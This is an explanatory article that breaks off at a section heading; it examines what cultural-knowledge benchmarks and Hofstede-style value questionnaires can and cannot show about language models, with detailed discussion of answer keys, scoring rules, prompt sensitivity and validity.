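# What cultural-knowledge benchmarks and value surveys can and cannot show about language models

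## What does it mean to test a language model on culture?

A language model is a computer system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to a prompt, which is the text a person or program gives it, including the question and any instructions. Since about 2020 researchers have tested how these systems handle cultural difference, mainly in two ways. Some write quizzes about customs, food and festivals and count the right answers. Others give a model questionnaires that social scientists wrote to compare the values of human populations, and see which country's answers the model's replies most resemble. Much of this work is called cultural alignment, which here means how closely a model's answers or behaviour match those of people in a given culture, usually a country.

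### Why researchers run these tests

People all over the world use the same few models, but the training material comes from a much smaller part of it. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *BLEND* that developers train most models mainly on English text with a Western outlook. Everyday facts, such as what people keep in the back yard, seldom appear in online text except for a few well-documented places such as North America. Developers then adjust the models using replies that people write or rate, and a few countries supply much of this labour. In *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that models did well on questions about North America and South Asia, and noted that the United States dominates web text while India is a large source of human annotation.

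One reason to test language models on culture is their effect on individual users. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which conversational systems without cultural awareness alienated people, who came to mistrust them and in some cases stopped using them. The paper also warns that, over time, biased models reinforce already dominant cultures and make the world more uniform. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes governments that pay for their own "sovereign" models and increasingly require audits that test how well a model fits local norms.

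### How a model answers a question

A language model generates its answer one token at a time rather than looking it up. It breaks the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In a multiple-choice test, this can end after very few tokens. Chiu and colleagues told models to output only A, B, C or D, and cut most models off after a single token.

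Suppose a model gives A a probability of 60%, B 25%, C 10% and D 5%. A researcher who asks once has a 60% chance of recording A. A setting called temperature (T) changes these probabilities. The software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the probability of A rises to about 83%, and at T = 2 it falls to about 43%. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely option, but in practice it may not. Didenko and colleagues report that the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The differences disappeared only when the lab used software whose arithmetic did not depend on how the server grouped incoming requests.

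Where the odds are lopsided, the lottery hardly matters. Chiu and colleagues checked this for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on several thousand true-or-false statements about customs. In about 92% of cases the model put more than 90% of the probability on its answer. (It was often confidently wrong: it got all four statements right for only about 60% of the underlying questions.)

The effect of wording is harder to remove, because the probabilities depend on the whole prompt. A new tone, another language or a different order of options changes them, even when a person would call the question the same. The option letters themselves can also affect the answer. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment with a balanced set of 1,000 questions in which LLaMA-30B picked A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Newer "reasoning" models write out working before they answer, and chance and wording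 affect that working too.

A model may also refuse to answer. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models ten value questions, and one model, Llama3.1-8B, declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt they tried. Each response a researcher records is one sample, under one wording, from a range of possible responses with different probabilities. Companies that sell access to models over the internet rarely reveal these probabilities, so the researcher has to estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the responses.

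### Questions with a key and questions without one

An item is a single question in a test or questionnaire. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A cultural knowledge test is a benchmark that scores models against right answers about the customs, objects or norms of a place. In one item from *CultureScope* (2025), the model must choose which element features prominently in Las Fallas, a festival in Valencia: ice sculptures, fireworks and bonfires, water fountains or sandcastles. The correct answer is fireworks and bonfires. Other items are open-ended. *Common to Whom?* (2026), a study of regional differences within India, includes a question about what foods people eat during festivals. Under its sorting rules, "sweets" counts as an answer, but "celebration" does not because it names no food.

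A model that picks the sandcastles has made a mistake that anyone in Valencia could correct. But the answer key for such an item is often based on a count of votes. Myung and colleagues asked people in each country which holiday families tend to reunite on. In the United States, Thanksgiving got four votes and Christmas two, while all five annotators in the United Kingdom named Christmas. The researchers accept any answer that an annotator from the country gave, so "Christmas" is right for both countries and "Thanksgiving" only for the United States.

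A value probe is a questionnaire about values put to a model, whose answers researchers compare with those of human populations. One item, from the World Values Survey, a long-running series of national surveys, asks "How important is God in your life?" on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* page gives an average of 7.33 across 87 countries between 1995 and 2005, but answers vary widely between countries. Of 1,200 Egyptians interviewed in 2018, 1,161 chose 10, according to the World Values Survey's *Importance of God (Q164)* (2023). In the Netherlands in 2022, the most common answer was 1, according to the World Values Survey's *Importance of God (Q164)* (2024). Answers in the American sample of 2017, also from the World Values Survey, lean towards 10, but a sizeable group chose 1.

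| Sample | Chose 1 | Chose 10 | Mean answer | Distance from a reply of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2018 | 0% | 96.8% | 9.96 | 2.96 |
| United States, 2017 | 15.7% | 39.3% | 6.72 | 0.28 |
| Netherlands, 2022 | 37.0% | 8.2% | 3.74 | 3.26 |

*These are raw counts, without the weights that survey researchers use to estimate a whole population. The percentages include people who gave no valid answer; the means leave them out.*

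A model that replies 7 has not made an error. The comparison shows only that its reply is close to the American average and about three points from the other two. No survey can settle whether the reply should be closer to Egypt's. A reply can also be close to a country's average without being typical of its people. A model that always replies 7 reproduces the American mean, but only 6% of the American respondents chose 7.

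The question is also odd because a language model has no life in which God could be important. Researchers deal with this by assigning an identity. Nguyen and Ahmad began their instructions with "You are a human being" and varied the phrasing from there. Yan Tao and colleagues, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), asked OpenAI's GPT models ten questions from the same family of surveys under ten phrasings and averaged the results. In both cases, the answers show what a model writes when told to speak as some unspecified person. That can still be worth knowing, because the same leanings might affect the advice it gives.

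Didenko and colleagues draw the same line, between items where a response can be objectively wrong and items where every option is legitimate. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) sorted 20 benchmarks by the idea of culture behind them and found that most of the prominent ones treat culture as either knowledge or preference. (Their scheme has two other classes, for culture as something people enact in context and for stereotyping.) The two families overlap slightly. In some tests, the model must say whether a behaviour is acceptable in a given country, and the majority judgement there counts as the correct answer. Such an item is about values, but it has a right answer because the model has to report what people there think rather than give its own view.

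### Culture by proxy

These items measure proxies for culture rather than culture itself. Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed more than 90 papers on culture and language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. The papers used measurable proxies instead. Demographic proxies, such as country, language, religion or age group, specify whose culture is being studied. Semantic proxies, such as food, etiquette or values, specify the subject matter. Every study needs one of each, even if its authors don't use these terms. The Las Fallas item combines festivals with Spain, and the God item combines values with whichever country the researcher compares with the model's reply.

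Countries and languages are the usual choices for the first kind. In the same review, 37 of 90 papers used region and 35 used language, with 17 using both. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) looked at 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality as the proxy.

Adilazuarda and colleagues call the use of proxies "wholly sensible", and it is hard to see what else a researcher could do. The problem comes when researchers draw broader conclusions than the proxy supports. For example, Las Fallas is a Valencian festival, and a person from Galicia may know little about it while being no less Spanish. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) states formally that a metric is meaningful only relative to a stated population and construct (the thing researchers hope to measure). Anthropologists would add that both kinds of item give only a "thin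 description", a statement that people of a certain type do or believe a certain thing, without the people's own account of why that a "thick description" would include.

### Reliability and validity

Two ideas from measurement theory recur throughout this field. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Navarro and Foxcroft's statistics textbook illustrates reliability with a bathroom scale, which shows the same number each time a person steps on it. Asking a person's mother how intelligent they are would be unreliable because her answer depends on the day. XYZ Homework's *Assessing the reliability of a measurement* adds that if the person on the scale is holding a sack of potatoes, the number will be just as steady but wrong.

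Nguyen and Ahmad apply the distinction between reliability and validity to value probes. In their account, a model's reply mixes at least three things: random variation, the effect of the particular wording, and whatever cultural leaning the model really has. Researchers can reduce the first by asking many times and estimate the second by rephrasing. But asking one badly framed question a thousand times only gives a very precise measurement of the leaning and the wording effect combined, so the result is reliable, which validity requires, but not necessarily valid.

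A knowledge test can also give consistent, above-chance scores to a method that doesn't understand the questions. Chiu and colleagues tried a crude rule on their own multiple-choice questions: ignore the question and choose the option whose wording another computer model rates closest in meaning to the name of the country. The rule got 40% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, and would get the same score every time.

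### Four conclusions that people draw from a score

The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another, so validity is a property of the claim. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) starts from the premise that stronger claims need more evidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses an analogy from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, in which the steps from a score to a conclusion are like the spans of a bridge. A conclusion that takes more steps to reach needs more evidence, because each step needs its own support.

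People who use these tests usually want to draw one of four conclusions, and the question about God shows that one can be true of a model while another is false. A model might correctly state that nearly all Egyptians in the survey chose 10, but reply 5 when asked for its own answer. It might reply 10 when told to be Egyptian, but write a tactless letter of condolence for a user in Cairo.

Test scores bear most directly on what a model knows about a culture. To support a claim about that knowledge, a test needs an answer key that people from the place would accept, questions whose answers a model cannot guess from surface clues, and enough questions to represent the wider subject.

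To show what values a model expresses, the evidence has to show that a leaning survives rewording and appears outside the questionnaire. The results so far are not encouraging. Didenko and colleagues cite one study in which the values that models reported correlated below 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In another, the median correlation between a model's questionnaire replies and its free-text responses to described situations was 0.04. "Expresses" is the right verb because none of these tests can establish that a model holds values as a person does.

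Researchers use a persona prompt to test whether a model can represent another group. The prompt tells the model to answer as a described person, such as a young woman from Egypt. Matching the group's average is not enough, because people within a group can differ widely, as in the American sample, where answers ranged from one end of the scale to the other. Nguyen and Ahmad cite work by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated survey responses matched human averages but were still unreliable for statistical inference.

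Most people outside the research field probably care most about whether a model serves users in a given culture well, but the available data measure this least directly. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (Bhatt and Diaz, 2024) distinguishes intrinsic evaluation, which checks what a model knows, from extrinsic evaluation, which examines what it produces in tasks like those of real users. Bhatt and Diaz asked six models of that time for explanations and children's stories for readers of 193 nationalities. The texts changed with the nationality. For example, an American Tommy found a red apple, while an Indian Raj played near a mango tree. But countries with similar values on two standard surveys did not get especially similar texts. The study measured similarity by word overlap, so this result casts doubt on survey scores as a guide to a model's output but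 does not show whether the stories were good. More local detail is also not always an improvement. Zhou and colleagues mention users who want a system to understand their dialect but not to write in it.

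## What do tests of cultural knowledge measure?

The meaning of a score on a cultural knowledge test depends on where the questions and the answer key came from. Some researchers ask local people for both. Others take facts from reference works or web pages and have a language model write the questions.

### Who writes the questions and the key

CulturalBench has 1,696 questions in English about 45 countries and regions. Chiu and colleagues first asked people what makes their culture different from mainstream American culture. One example was that Singaporeans reserve seats with packets of tissues. A language model turned each idea into a question with four options, and the person who contributed the idea tried the question on a model and reworded it to make it harder. One tip in the instructions was to add a wrong option that would be right in the United States. For a question about when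 young Germans typically start drinking, the suggested options were 14, 16, 18 and 21, with 14 as the right answer and 21 as the American one.

The team then showed each of the roughly 3,000 usable questions to five people from the relevant country who had mainly lived there before the age of 18. These checkers could tick more than one option, say that no option was right, or say they did not know. A question stayed in the test only if at least four of the five ticked the same answer, and more than 40% of the questions failed.

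BLEnD covers everyday life in 16 countries and regions and uses the same 500 questions for all of them. Myung and colleagues had contributors from each place write questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. They removed questions that made sense for only one country, put each country's name into the rest, and translated them, so the questions exist in 13 languages. Five people from each place then each wrote up to three short answers to every question. On average, 3.16 of the five gave the most common answer, so many of these questions would have failed the CulturalBench rule.

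BLEnD has two formats with different answer keys. The short-answer format accepts any answer that a local annotator gave, such as "Christmas" for American family reunions. Software matches responses to the key and sometimes misses a correct answer in an unexpected form. The multiple-choice format, which is only in English, accepts only the most popular local answer, which would be "Thanksgiving" for American family reunions. Its wrong options are answers that people in other countries gave to the same question.

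*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) took its norms from the Cultural Atlas, a reference work that several Australian organisations created to teach Australians about other cultures. OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo turned the Atlas's etiquette entries for 75 countries into 2,633 very short stories without place names. In one, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model being tested must answer yes, no or neutral when asked whether this was acceptable. For Egypt the expected answer is no, because the rule there is to leave a little food to show appreciation. *NormAd* tested each story with three amounts of help: the country alone, the country plus a general value (here, appreciation of the host's effort), or the rule itself.

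GPT-4 also did most of the checking for NormAd. Human workers reviewed a sample of 300 stories and agreed with the researchers' choices about 84% of the time. The workers came from the United States, Mexico and India, so no local person reviewed the stories for most of the 75 countries.

*CultureScope* automates the process almost completely. Experts drew up a scheme of 140 topics, from units of measurement to family structure, and software searched the web for each one. GPT-4o extracted about 12,000 statements about Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures, and a language model wrote 44,100 questions from them. Human experts approved at least 97% of the samples they reviewed. When reviewing questions, however, they mainly checked that the question, answer and source statement were consistent, which is a weaker standard than asking five local people what they do.

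| Test and format | What counts as a right reply | Expected score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench, multiple choice | The right letter out of four | 25% |
| CulturalBench, true or false | The right judgement on all four options | 6.25% |
| BLEnD, multiple choice | The most popular local answer out of four options | 25% |
| BLEnD, short answer | Any answer that a local annotator gave | Close to 0% |
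| NormAd | The right label out of yes, no and neutral | About 33% |

### Turning one question into four

CulturalBench-Hard, the true-or-false version of CulturalBench, uses the same questions as the multiple-choice version. For the question about reserving seats in Singapore, the model gets four separate prompts, each containing the question and one option, such as a packet of tissues or a book. It must answer "true" or "false" to each, and it earns the point only if all four answers are right. Someone who tosses a coin for each answer succeeds with probability ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16, or 6.25%. Most questions have one right option, and on those, someone who guesses "true" a quarter of the time would succeed with probability ¼ × (¾)³, or about 10.5%.

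The best model in the study, OpenAI's o1, scored 89.6% on multiple choice and 61.4% on the true-or-false version. Chiu and colleagues suspect that models do well on multiple choice partly by guessing, since they can often pick the most likely of four options without knowing much. That is probably part of the explanation, but the true-or-false score would be lower anyway, because a model must judge all four statements correctly to get credit. A model that judged 90% of single statements correctly, with independent errors, would get all four right only 66% of the time.

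The human score also needs careful interpretation. The paper reports 92.4% for both versions, but the human checkers saw the four options side by side, which is easier than judging each one in isolation. The team had already dropped the questions on which people disagreed.

### Questions with several right answers

Chiu and colleagues give the example of a question about which utensils Chinese people usually use. Suppose the options are chopsticks, a spoon, a fork and a knife, and at least four of the five Chinese checkers select both chopsticks and the spoon. If an ordinary multiple-choice question accepted only "chopsticks", a model that chose the spoon would lose the point for a true answer. The multiple-choice version of CulturalBench avoids this with combined options such as "chopsticks and spoon". In the true-or-false version, a model scores only if it marks chopsticks and the spoon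 true and the fork and knife false. A model that accepts only chopsticks therefore scores zero, even though it judges three of the four options correctly.

The 23 models averaged 49.6% on questions with one right answer and 20.9% on questions with several, a gap of 28.7 points, compared with 6.1 points for people. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models tend to settle on the most typical answer. But only 142 of the 1,696 questions have several right answers, so this weakness has little effect on the overall score.

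Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, think the problem lies in the questions. One BLEnD question is about what young people in Spain usually drink at nightclubs. Any answer is what linguists call a generic, a loose generalisation that allows for exceptions, so two Spaniards can give different answers without either being mistaken.

A majority vote turns one of these generalisations into the official answer, which works against minority practices. Suppose 30% of a country's people follow a practice, and each checker ticks an option only if they do it themselves. The chance that at least four of five randomly chosen checkers tick it is about 3%. If half the population follows the practice, the chance is 19%, and even if 80% do, it is only 74%. Real checkers may tick what they think other people do, so these figures are only a rough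 guide. If another option gets four votes, the minority practice counts as false, and a model that accepts it loses the point. If no option gets four votes, the question is dropped from the test.

Checkers from elsewhere in the United Kingdom may not know Welsh customs, so Chiu and colleagues had people living in Wales recheck questions about them. They could do this only for groups within the United Kingdom and the United States, because the recruitment platform did not let them select people this narrowly in most other places.

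The short-answer key in BLEnD is more likely to include minority practices, since one person's answer is enough. On the same assumptions, the practice that 30% of people follow would have an 83% chance of getting into the key. But one eccentric annotator can also make a strange answer count as right.

### What models have scored

Most published results are for models that newer ones have since replaced. In BLEnD, 16 models available in 2024 averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. Some of that gap comes from language. For languages with little text online, models did better when the question was in English, so a score in Amharic depends on both knowledge of Ethiopia and command of Amharic. North and South Korea share a language, so comparing them isolates cultural knowledge better. GPT-4, the best model in the study, scored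 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea.

In NormAd, GPT-4 labelled 87.6% of the stories correctly when given the rule. The best models scored between 51% and 56% when given only the country, and between 59% and 63% when also given the general value. People scored higher in small trials. Two graduate students scored 95.6% with the rule, and students from India, China and South Korea scored about 92% on 36 stories with the country and value.

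Models did worst on the neutral stories. Five of the best models averaged only 42% on them, even when given the rule. But the "neutral" label is debatable. In a story for Mexico, Alex shares a meal with a friend who turns up unexpectedly, while the rule is about complimenting the food. The answer key says "neutral" because the rule has nothing to do with what Alex did. A model that said Alex behaved acceptably would be marked wrong, though it would hardly be mistaken about Mexican etiquette.

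The CulturalBench results go up to early 2025. On the true-or-false version, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 34.5%, GPT-4o 60.5%, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, 57.3%. The paper's summary gives a range of 28.7% to 61.5%, but its full results include Mixtral 8x7B at 21.2%. *CultureScope* reports higher scores. Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model from 2025, got 89.3% on Chinese-language questions about China, while the best score on Spanish-language questions about Spanish-speaking cultures was GPT-4o's 76.1%. None of these results cover the strongest models of late 2026.

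### What a high score may reflect

A model may do well on a test because the answers are easy to find online. Branco and colleagues criticise tests of encyclopedic facts for this reason, and cite several, including CultureScope, on which models scored between 70% and 90% as soon as the test appeared. Scores that high leave little room to separate good models from better ones. A model that learned a fact from a web page still knows it, but generalising from its score is risky because it may know far less about customs that nobody has written up.

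The answer options can also reveal the correct answer. Choosing answers using only the country's name beats random guessing on CulturalBench, and BLEnD may allow a similar shortcut. If a question asks about a Greek snack and the options come from Greece, Korea, Mexico and Nigeria, a model only has to recognise which one sounds Greek. Still, the average scores for each country on BLEnD's multiple-choice questions and its English short-answer questions had a correlation of 0.98. This suggests that guessing may raise the scores but hardly changes which countries models do badly on.

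Leaked test items are harder to rule out. CulturalBench, BLEnD and NormAd are all online, where developers gather training text, so later models may have been trained on the questions and answers. If scores rise from one generation of models to the next, the cause could be better knowledge, leaked items or both, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Branco and colleagues share their test about Portugal only with people who give a reason for wanting it.

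Their test also shows how much it helps a model to be told which country a question is about. People who talk to a chatbot seldom add "in Portugal" to their questions, so the 327 questions never mention the country. One of them is about the year of the republican revolution. The only clue to the country is that the questions are in European Portuguese. The researchers asked each question on its own, and then again with an instruction to assume the context of Portuguese culture.

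| Model | Question alone | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google, 2025) | 35.8% | 77.7% |
| Llama 70B (Meta) | 25.7% | 63.3% |
| Gervásio 70B (Llama 70B with further training for Portuguese) | 39.8% | 60.9% |

On a Portuguese version of BLEnD, whose questions name the country, the instruction barely changed Gemini's score (55.2% without it, 54.7% with it).

Branco and colleagues regard the higher scores as inflated, but the two columns may instead measure different things. The score with the instruction is closer to a measure of the model's knowledge of Portugal, while the score without it also depends on whether the model interprets the question as being about Portugal. The results for Llama and Gervásio support this reading. Gervásio scored 14 points higher than Llama without the instruction, but Llama scored slightly higher with it. Gervásio's extra training seems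 to have made it more likely to interpret questions as being about Portugal without adding to its knowledge of the country.

It is useful for a model to assume the right country when a question doesn't name one, and a test that names the country cannot measure this ability. But the low scores in the table don't measure how much a model knows about Portuguese culture, partly because the question writers were instructed to prefer questions that ChatGPT and similar models got wrong. CulturalBench has the same limitation because its contributors reworded questions to make them harder for a model.

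### The case for knowledge tests

The main advantage of these tests is that anyone who knows a place can confirm the errors about it, and developers can try to correct them. When Myung and colleagues had people review GPT-4's wrong answers, they found that it had named "Ruslan Cfrov" as the most famous basketball player in Azerbaijan, which has no famous player of that name. It often answered questions about food in West Java with "seblak", a well-known local dish, whatever the occasion. Many of its answers about North Korea described South Korea.

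Using the same questions everywhere also makes gaps between countries visible. Models from a region's own companies do not always do best on questions about that region. On CulturalBench's Western Europe questions, Mistral Large, from a French company, scored 44.6%, against 56.2% for GPT-4o. The Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B also trailed GPT-4o on East Asia. On BLEnD, however, an earlier Qwen model did best on questions about China. Both results may be right, because BLEnD's questions about China were in Chinese, while CulturalBench is in English and its East Asian questions also cover Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

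Many practical tasks require this sort of knowledge. Zhou and colleagues, who criticize the tests, give the example of software that shops for food and must follow a user's religious dietary laws. A program that does not know the laws will eventually break them. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model will fail at some tasks, unless language or the scoring rule caused the low score. A high score is less informative because it rules out only one possible cause of failure.

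### Is culture more than trivia?

Zhou and colleagues argue that culture is a process that people take part in, rather than a collection of trivia. They draw on the sociolinguistic idea that a word or habit can point to a social identity. For example, people in the American Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop", so the word is a clue to where a speaker comes from. Once people notice the link, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes common knowledge, and such beliefs can persist after the facts change. People still describe Pittsburgh residents in terms that go back to the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care or higher education.

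Some researchers collect statements with phrases such as "in this group, people believe that" from the internet. Zhou and colleagues say that these researchers are mainly collecting stereotypes, because the statements record what writers think about a group. Customs that nobody comments on never enter the data. Isolated facts also leave out what an act means in a particular situation. In one study they cite, Asian American high-school students used the same "foreign" way of speaking to accommodate immigrant parents and to mock their classmates.

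The objection applies most strongly to CultureScope, because its facts come from web pages. It applies less strongly to CulturalBench, which asked people how their culture differs from America's, a question that encourages them to name familiar contrasts. BLEnD asked people about ordinary life where they come from, so its answers are closer to reports of what people do. Those answers are still generalisations, but calling them all stereotypes would be too strong.

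A description of a culture can be accurate without showing which facts matter to its people. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) compared models' descriptions of countries with what local people said in surveys. The models covered every aspect of a culture, as an encyclopedia would, but their descriptions did not reflect local people's priorities. Knowledge tests cannot detect this failing, because they give every item the same weight. Branco and colleagues tried to avoid an outsider's view by letting Portuguese students decide what counted as culture. But their examples of good questions include trivia, such as who the first king was and how many World Cups the national team has won.

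Some researchers have moved to scenarios instead. In *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed accuracy scores miss whether a model can recognise a local norm and adjust its reply to it, and they want tests that measure this. NormAd partly does so, because the model has to apply a norm to a scene. But its results suggest that recall is still the main obstacle. GPT-4 did fairly well when it was given the rule, which made the task mostly reading comprehension. When models were given only the country, none scored above 56%. Some of the drop may come from the neutral stories, whose label depends on a rule that the model no longer sees. But much of what the models lacked was the rule itself, such as the Egyptian custom of leaving a little food, which a trivia question could have tested directly.

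Each NormAd story also depends on a single rule that is supposed to hold for a whole country, which is the feature Zhou and colleagues object to most. A guest in Cairo might behave differently with an old friend than with a new employer. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Cultural Atlas records only the dominant practice in each country and that their test treats culture as fixed. So the trivia objection still applies to the claim that a high NormAd score proves a model understands a culture, but not to the narrower claim that the model knows the rules in the Atlas and can apply them to simple cases.

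A later test, *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), puts more weight on interpretation. It has 4,530 questions in Chinese and Spanish about encounters between cultures. The paper points out that a model may recite Spanish table manners and still fail to predict which of them a Chinese guest would find awkward. The test also includes concepts with no real equivalent in the other language, such as the Chinese *yuan*, which does not simply mean *destino* (destiny). The best average score without extra help was 41%, by GPT-4o in Chinese. The same model got 77% on the Chinese-language questions about China in CultureScope, which comes from largely the same research group. The two tests differ in their questions and scoring, so the gap does not directly measure missing understanding, but one would expect such a gap if models were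 better at recalling cultural facts than at interpreting them.

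## What can Hofstede's questionnaire tell us about a language model?

Many value probes take their questions from the Values Survey Module (VSM), a questionnaire by the Dutch social scientist Geert Hofstede. It is convenient because it has only 24 questions about values and volunteers have translated it into about 20 languages. Researchers can also convert a group's answers into six scores and compare them with published scores for more than 100 countries and regions.

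### From a staff survey at IBM to six dimensions

Between 1967 and 1972, IBM surveyed its employees around the world. Hofstede used their answers to compare national cultures in his 1980 book, *Culture's Consequences*. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) puts the number of participants at 116,000, from 40 countries.

The book described four dimensions: power distance, individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. Long-term orientation came later, from a survey of Chinese values by Michael Bond in Hong Kong. The sixth, indulgence, came from Michael Minkov's analysis of World Values Survey questions about happiness, freedom and leisure.

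IBM's staff were not typical of their countries' populations. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, describe them as mostly male, well paid and highly educated. In 2002 the management scholar Brendan McSweeney argued that employees of one company cannot represent a nation. Hofstede replied that the study had measured differences between nations, which any set of equivalent samples can reveal. Hofstede (2013), in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, makes the same case, arguing that comparing people in the same seven occupations at the same company kept the corporate culture constant. This is a reasonable defence of the measured differences between countries, but it gives less support to the idea that a country's score is meaningful on its own. Much of the trouble with using the questionnaire on language models comes from treating the scores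 that way.

The choice of questions was also partly an accident, because IBM had not written its survey to compare cultures. Hofstede picked out the useful questions afterwards and derived his dimensions from them. He liked to say that "dimensions do not exist" and are only an aid to understanding, according to Geert Hofstede BV's *Dimension data matrix*, the page from which researchers download the published scores.

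### How 24 answers become six scores

The current version is the VSM 2013. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), ten questions concern an ideal job, such as how important it is to have a boss one can respect. Four concern private life, and the other ten cover feelings, health, national pride and opinions about management. Every question has five possible answers, numbered 1 to 5. (Six further questions ask about age, education and the like.)

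Each dimension uses four questions, and no question counts towards two dimensions. The researcher averages the group's answers to each question and then combines the averages. For power distance the formula is:

35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

Here m07 is the mean answer to question 7, and so on, and C is a constant that the researcher chooses. Question 7 asks how important it is that your boss consults you, and question 2 asks how important it is to have a boss you can respect. On both, 1 means "of utmost importance" and 5 "of very little or no importance". Question 20 asks how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, from never (1) to always (5). Question 23 asks whether you agree that no one should have two bosses, from strongly agree (1) to strongly disagree (5). A group therefore scores high if its members care little about being consulted, care a lot about having a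 boss they can respect, say subordinates are often afraid to contradict their boss, and agree that no one should have two bosses.

Suppose the four means, in the order of the formula, are 2.0, 1.5, 3.0 and 3.2. The first part gives 35 × 0.5 = 17.5 and the second gives 25 × (−0.2) = −5, so the group's power distance is 12.5 + C.

The other formulas have the same form, as Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, set out:

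| Dimension | What a high score means | Formula, before adding C |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Less powerful people expect and accept unequal power | 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) |
| Individualism | People look after only themselves and their immediate families | 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) |
| Masculinity | Society favours achievement, assertiveness and material success | 35(m05 − m03) + 35(m08 − m10) |
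| Uncertainty avoidance | Ambiguous situations make people uncomfortable | 40(m18 − m15) + 25(m21 − m24) |
| Long-term orientation | Society encourages thrift and education as preparation for the future | 40(m13 − m14) + 25(m19 − m22) |
| Indulgence | Society lets people enjoy life and have fun | 35(m12 − m11) + 40(m17 − m16) |

*The second masculinity weight is 35, as in the VSM 2013 manual; Masoud and colleagues misprint it as 25.*

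The large weights suit large groups. If one person in a group of 100 changes their answer to question 7 by one step, the group's power distance score changes by 0.35 points. For a model that gives the same answer every time, a one-step difference in that answer changes the score by 35 points.

Masoud and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, one tuned for conversation in English and the other in Chinese. They asked both to answer as a Chinese person how often they were happy. The English version replied "usually" and the Chinese version "never". Those answers are three steps apart on question 16, which has a weight of 40. This question alone therefore puts the two versions 120 points apart on indulgence, although the published scores mostly run from 0 to 100.

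Some questions make little sense for a model. Over half the weight in uncertainty avoidance falls on two questions about the respondent's health (m18) and nervousness (m15). Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, found that models often avoid a direct answer to questions of this kind, and that the question about pride in one's country got the fewest usable replies. They mention another research team that filled such gaps with a neutral 3. The formula multiplies the difference between the health and nervousness answers by 40, so if both are 3, that term is zero and the score depends entirely on two questions about managers and company rules.

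### A score with no fixed zero

The constant C can be positive or negative. Masoud and colleagues explain that researchers use it to shift scores into the range from 0 to 100, or to line up new results with Hofstede's older ones. Within a single study, C doesn't change the differences between groups, because it adds the same amount to every group's score. But Hofstede's published scores don't include their constants, so nobody knows which C to use when comparing a new score with them.

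For the group with a power distance of 12.5 + C, the same answers can correctly produce different scores, depending on the value of C. If C is 0, the score is 12.5, close to the bottom of the usual scale. If C is 50, the score is 62.5. If C is 91.5, the score is 104, the highest published figure for this dimension, which Geert Hofstede BV gives for Malaysia and Slovakia.

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn conclude that absolute scores cannot be compared. A statement such as "this model is eight points from Germany on power distance" therefore has no definite meaning, because a different choice of the constant C would change the eight. They also looked for constants that would bring their ten models' scores into the range from 0 to 100, but the scores were too spread out for any single constant to work, so they left C at zero.

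With people, a researcher can survey a new sample in a country that already has a published score and choose C so that the new sample's score matches it. Doing the same with a model would mean deciding in advance which of its answers are correct. For example, if the researcher chose C so that the model's answers as an American produced the published American score, the model would match the United States perfectly, whatever it had answered.

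Two kinds of comparison do not depend on the constant C. The first is the difference between two profiles on the same dimension. If a model scores 12.5 + C when answering as an Egyptian and −10 + C when answering as an American, the gap is 22.5 points whatever C is. Researchers can compare this gap with the published gap between the two countries, as *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) does for a model called JEV. The second is the order of several countries on one dimension, which stays the same when C is added to every score.

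The order of the six dimensions within one country depends on the constants, because each dimension has its own. Changing one constant can make a model that seemed more individualist than indulgent seem more indulgent instead. At least one well-known study relies on this kind of order.

### What could "matched samples" mean for a model?

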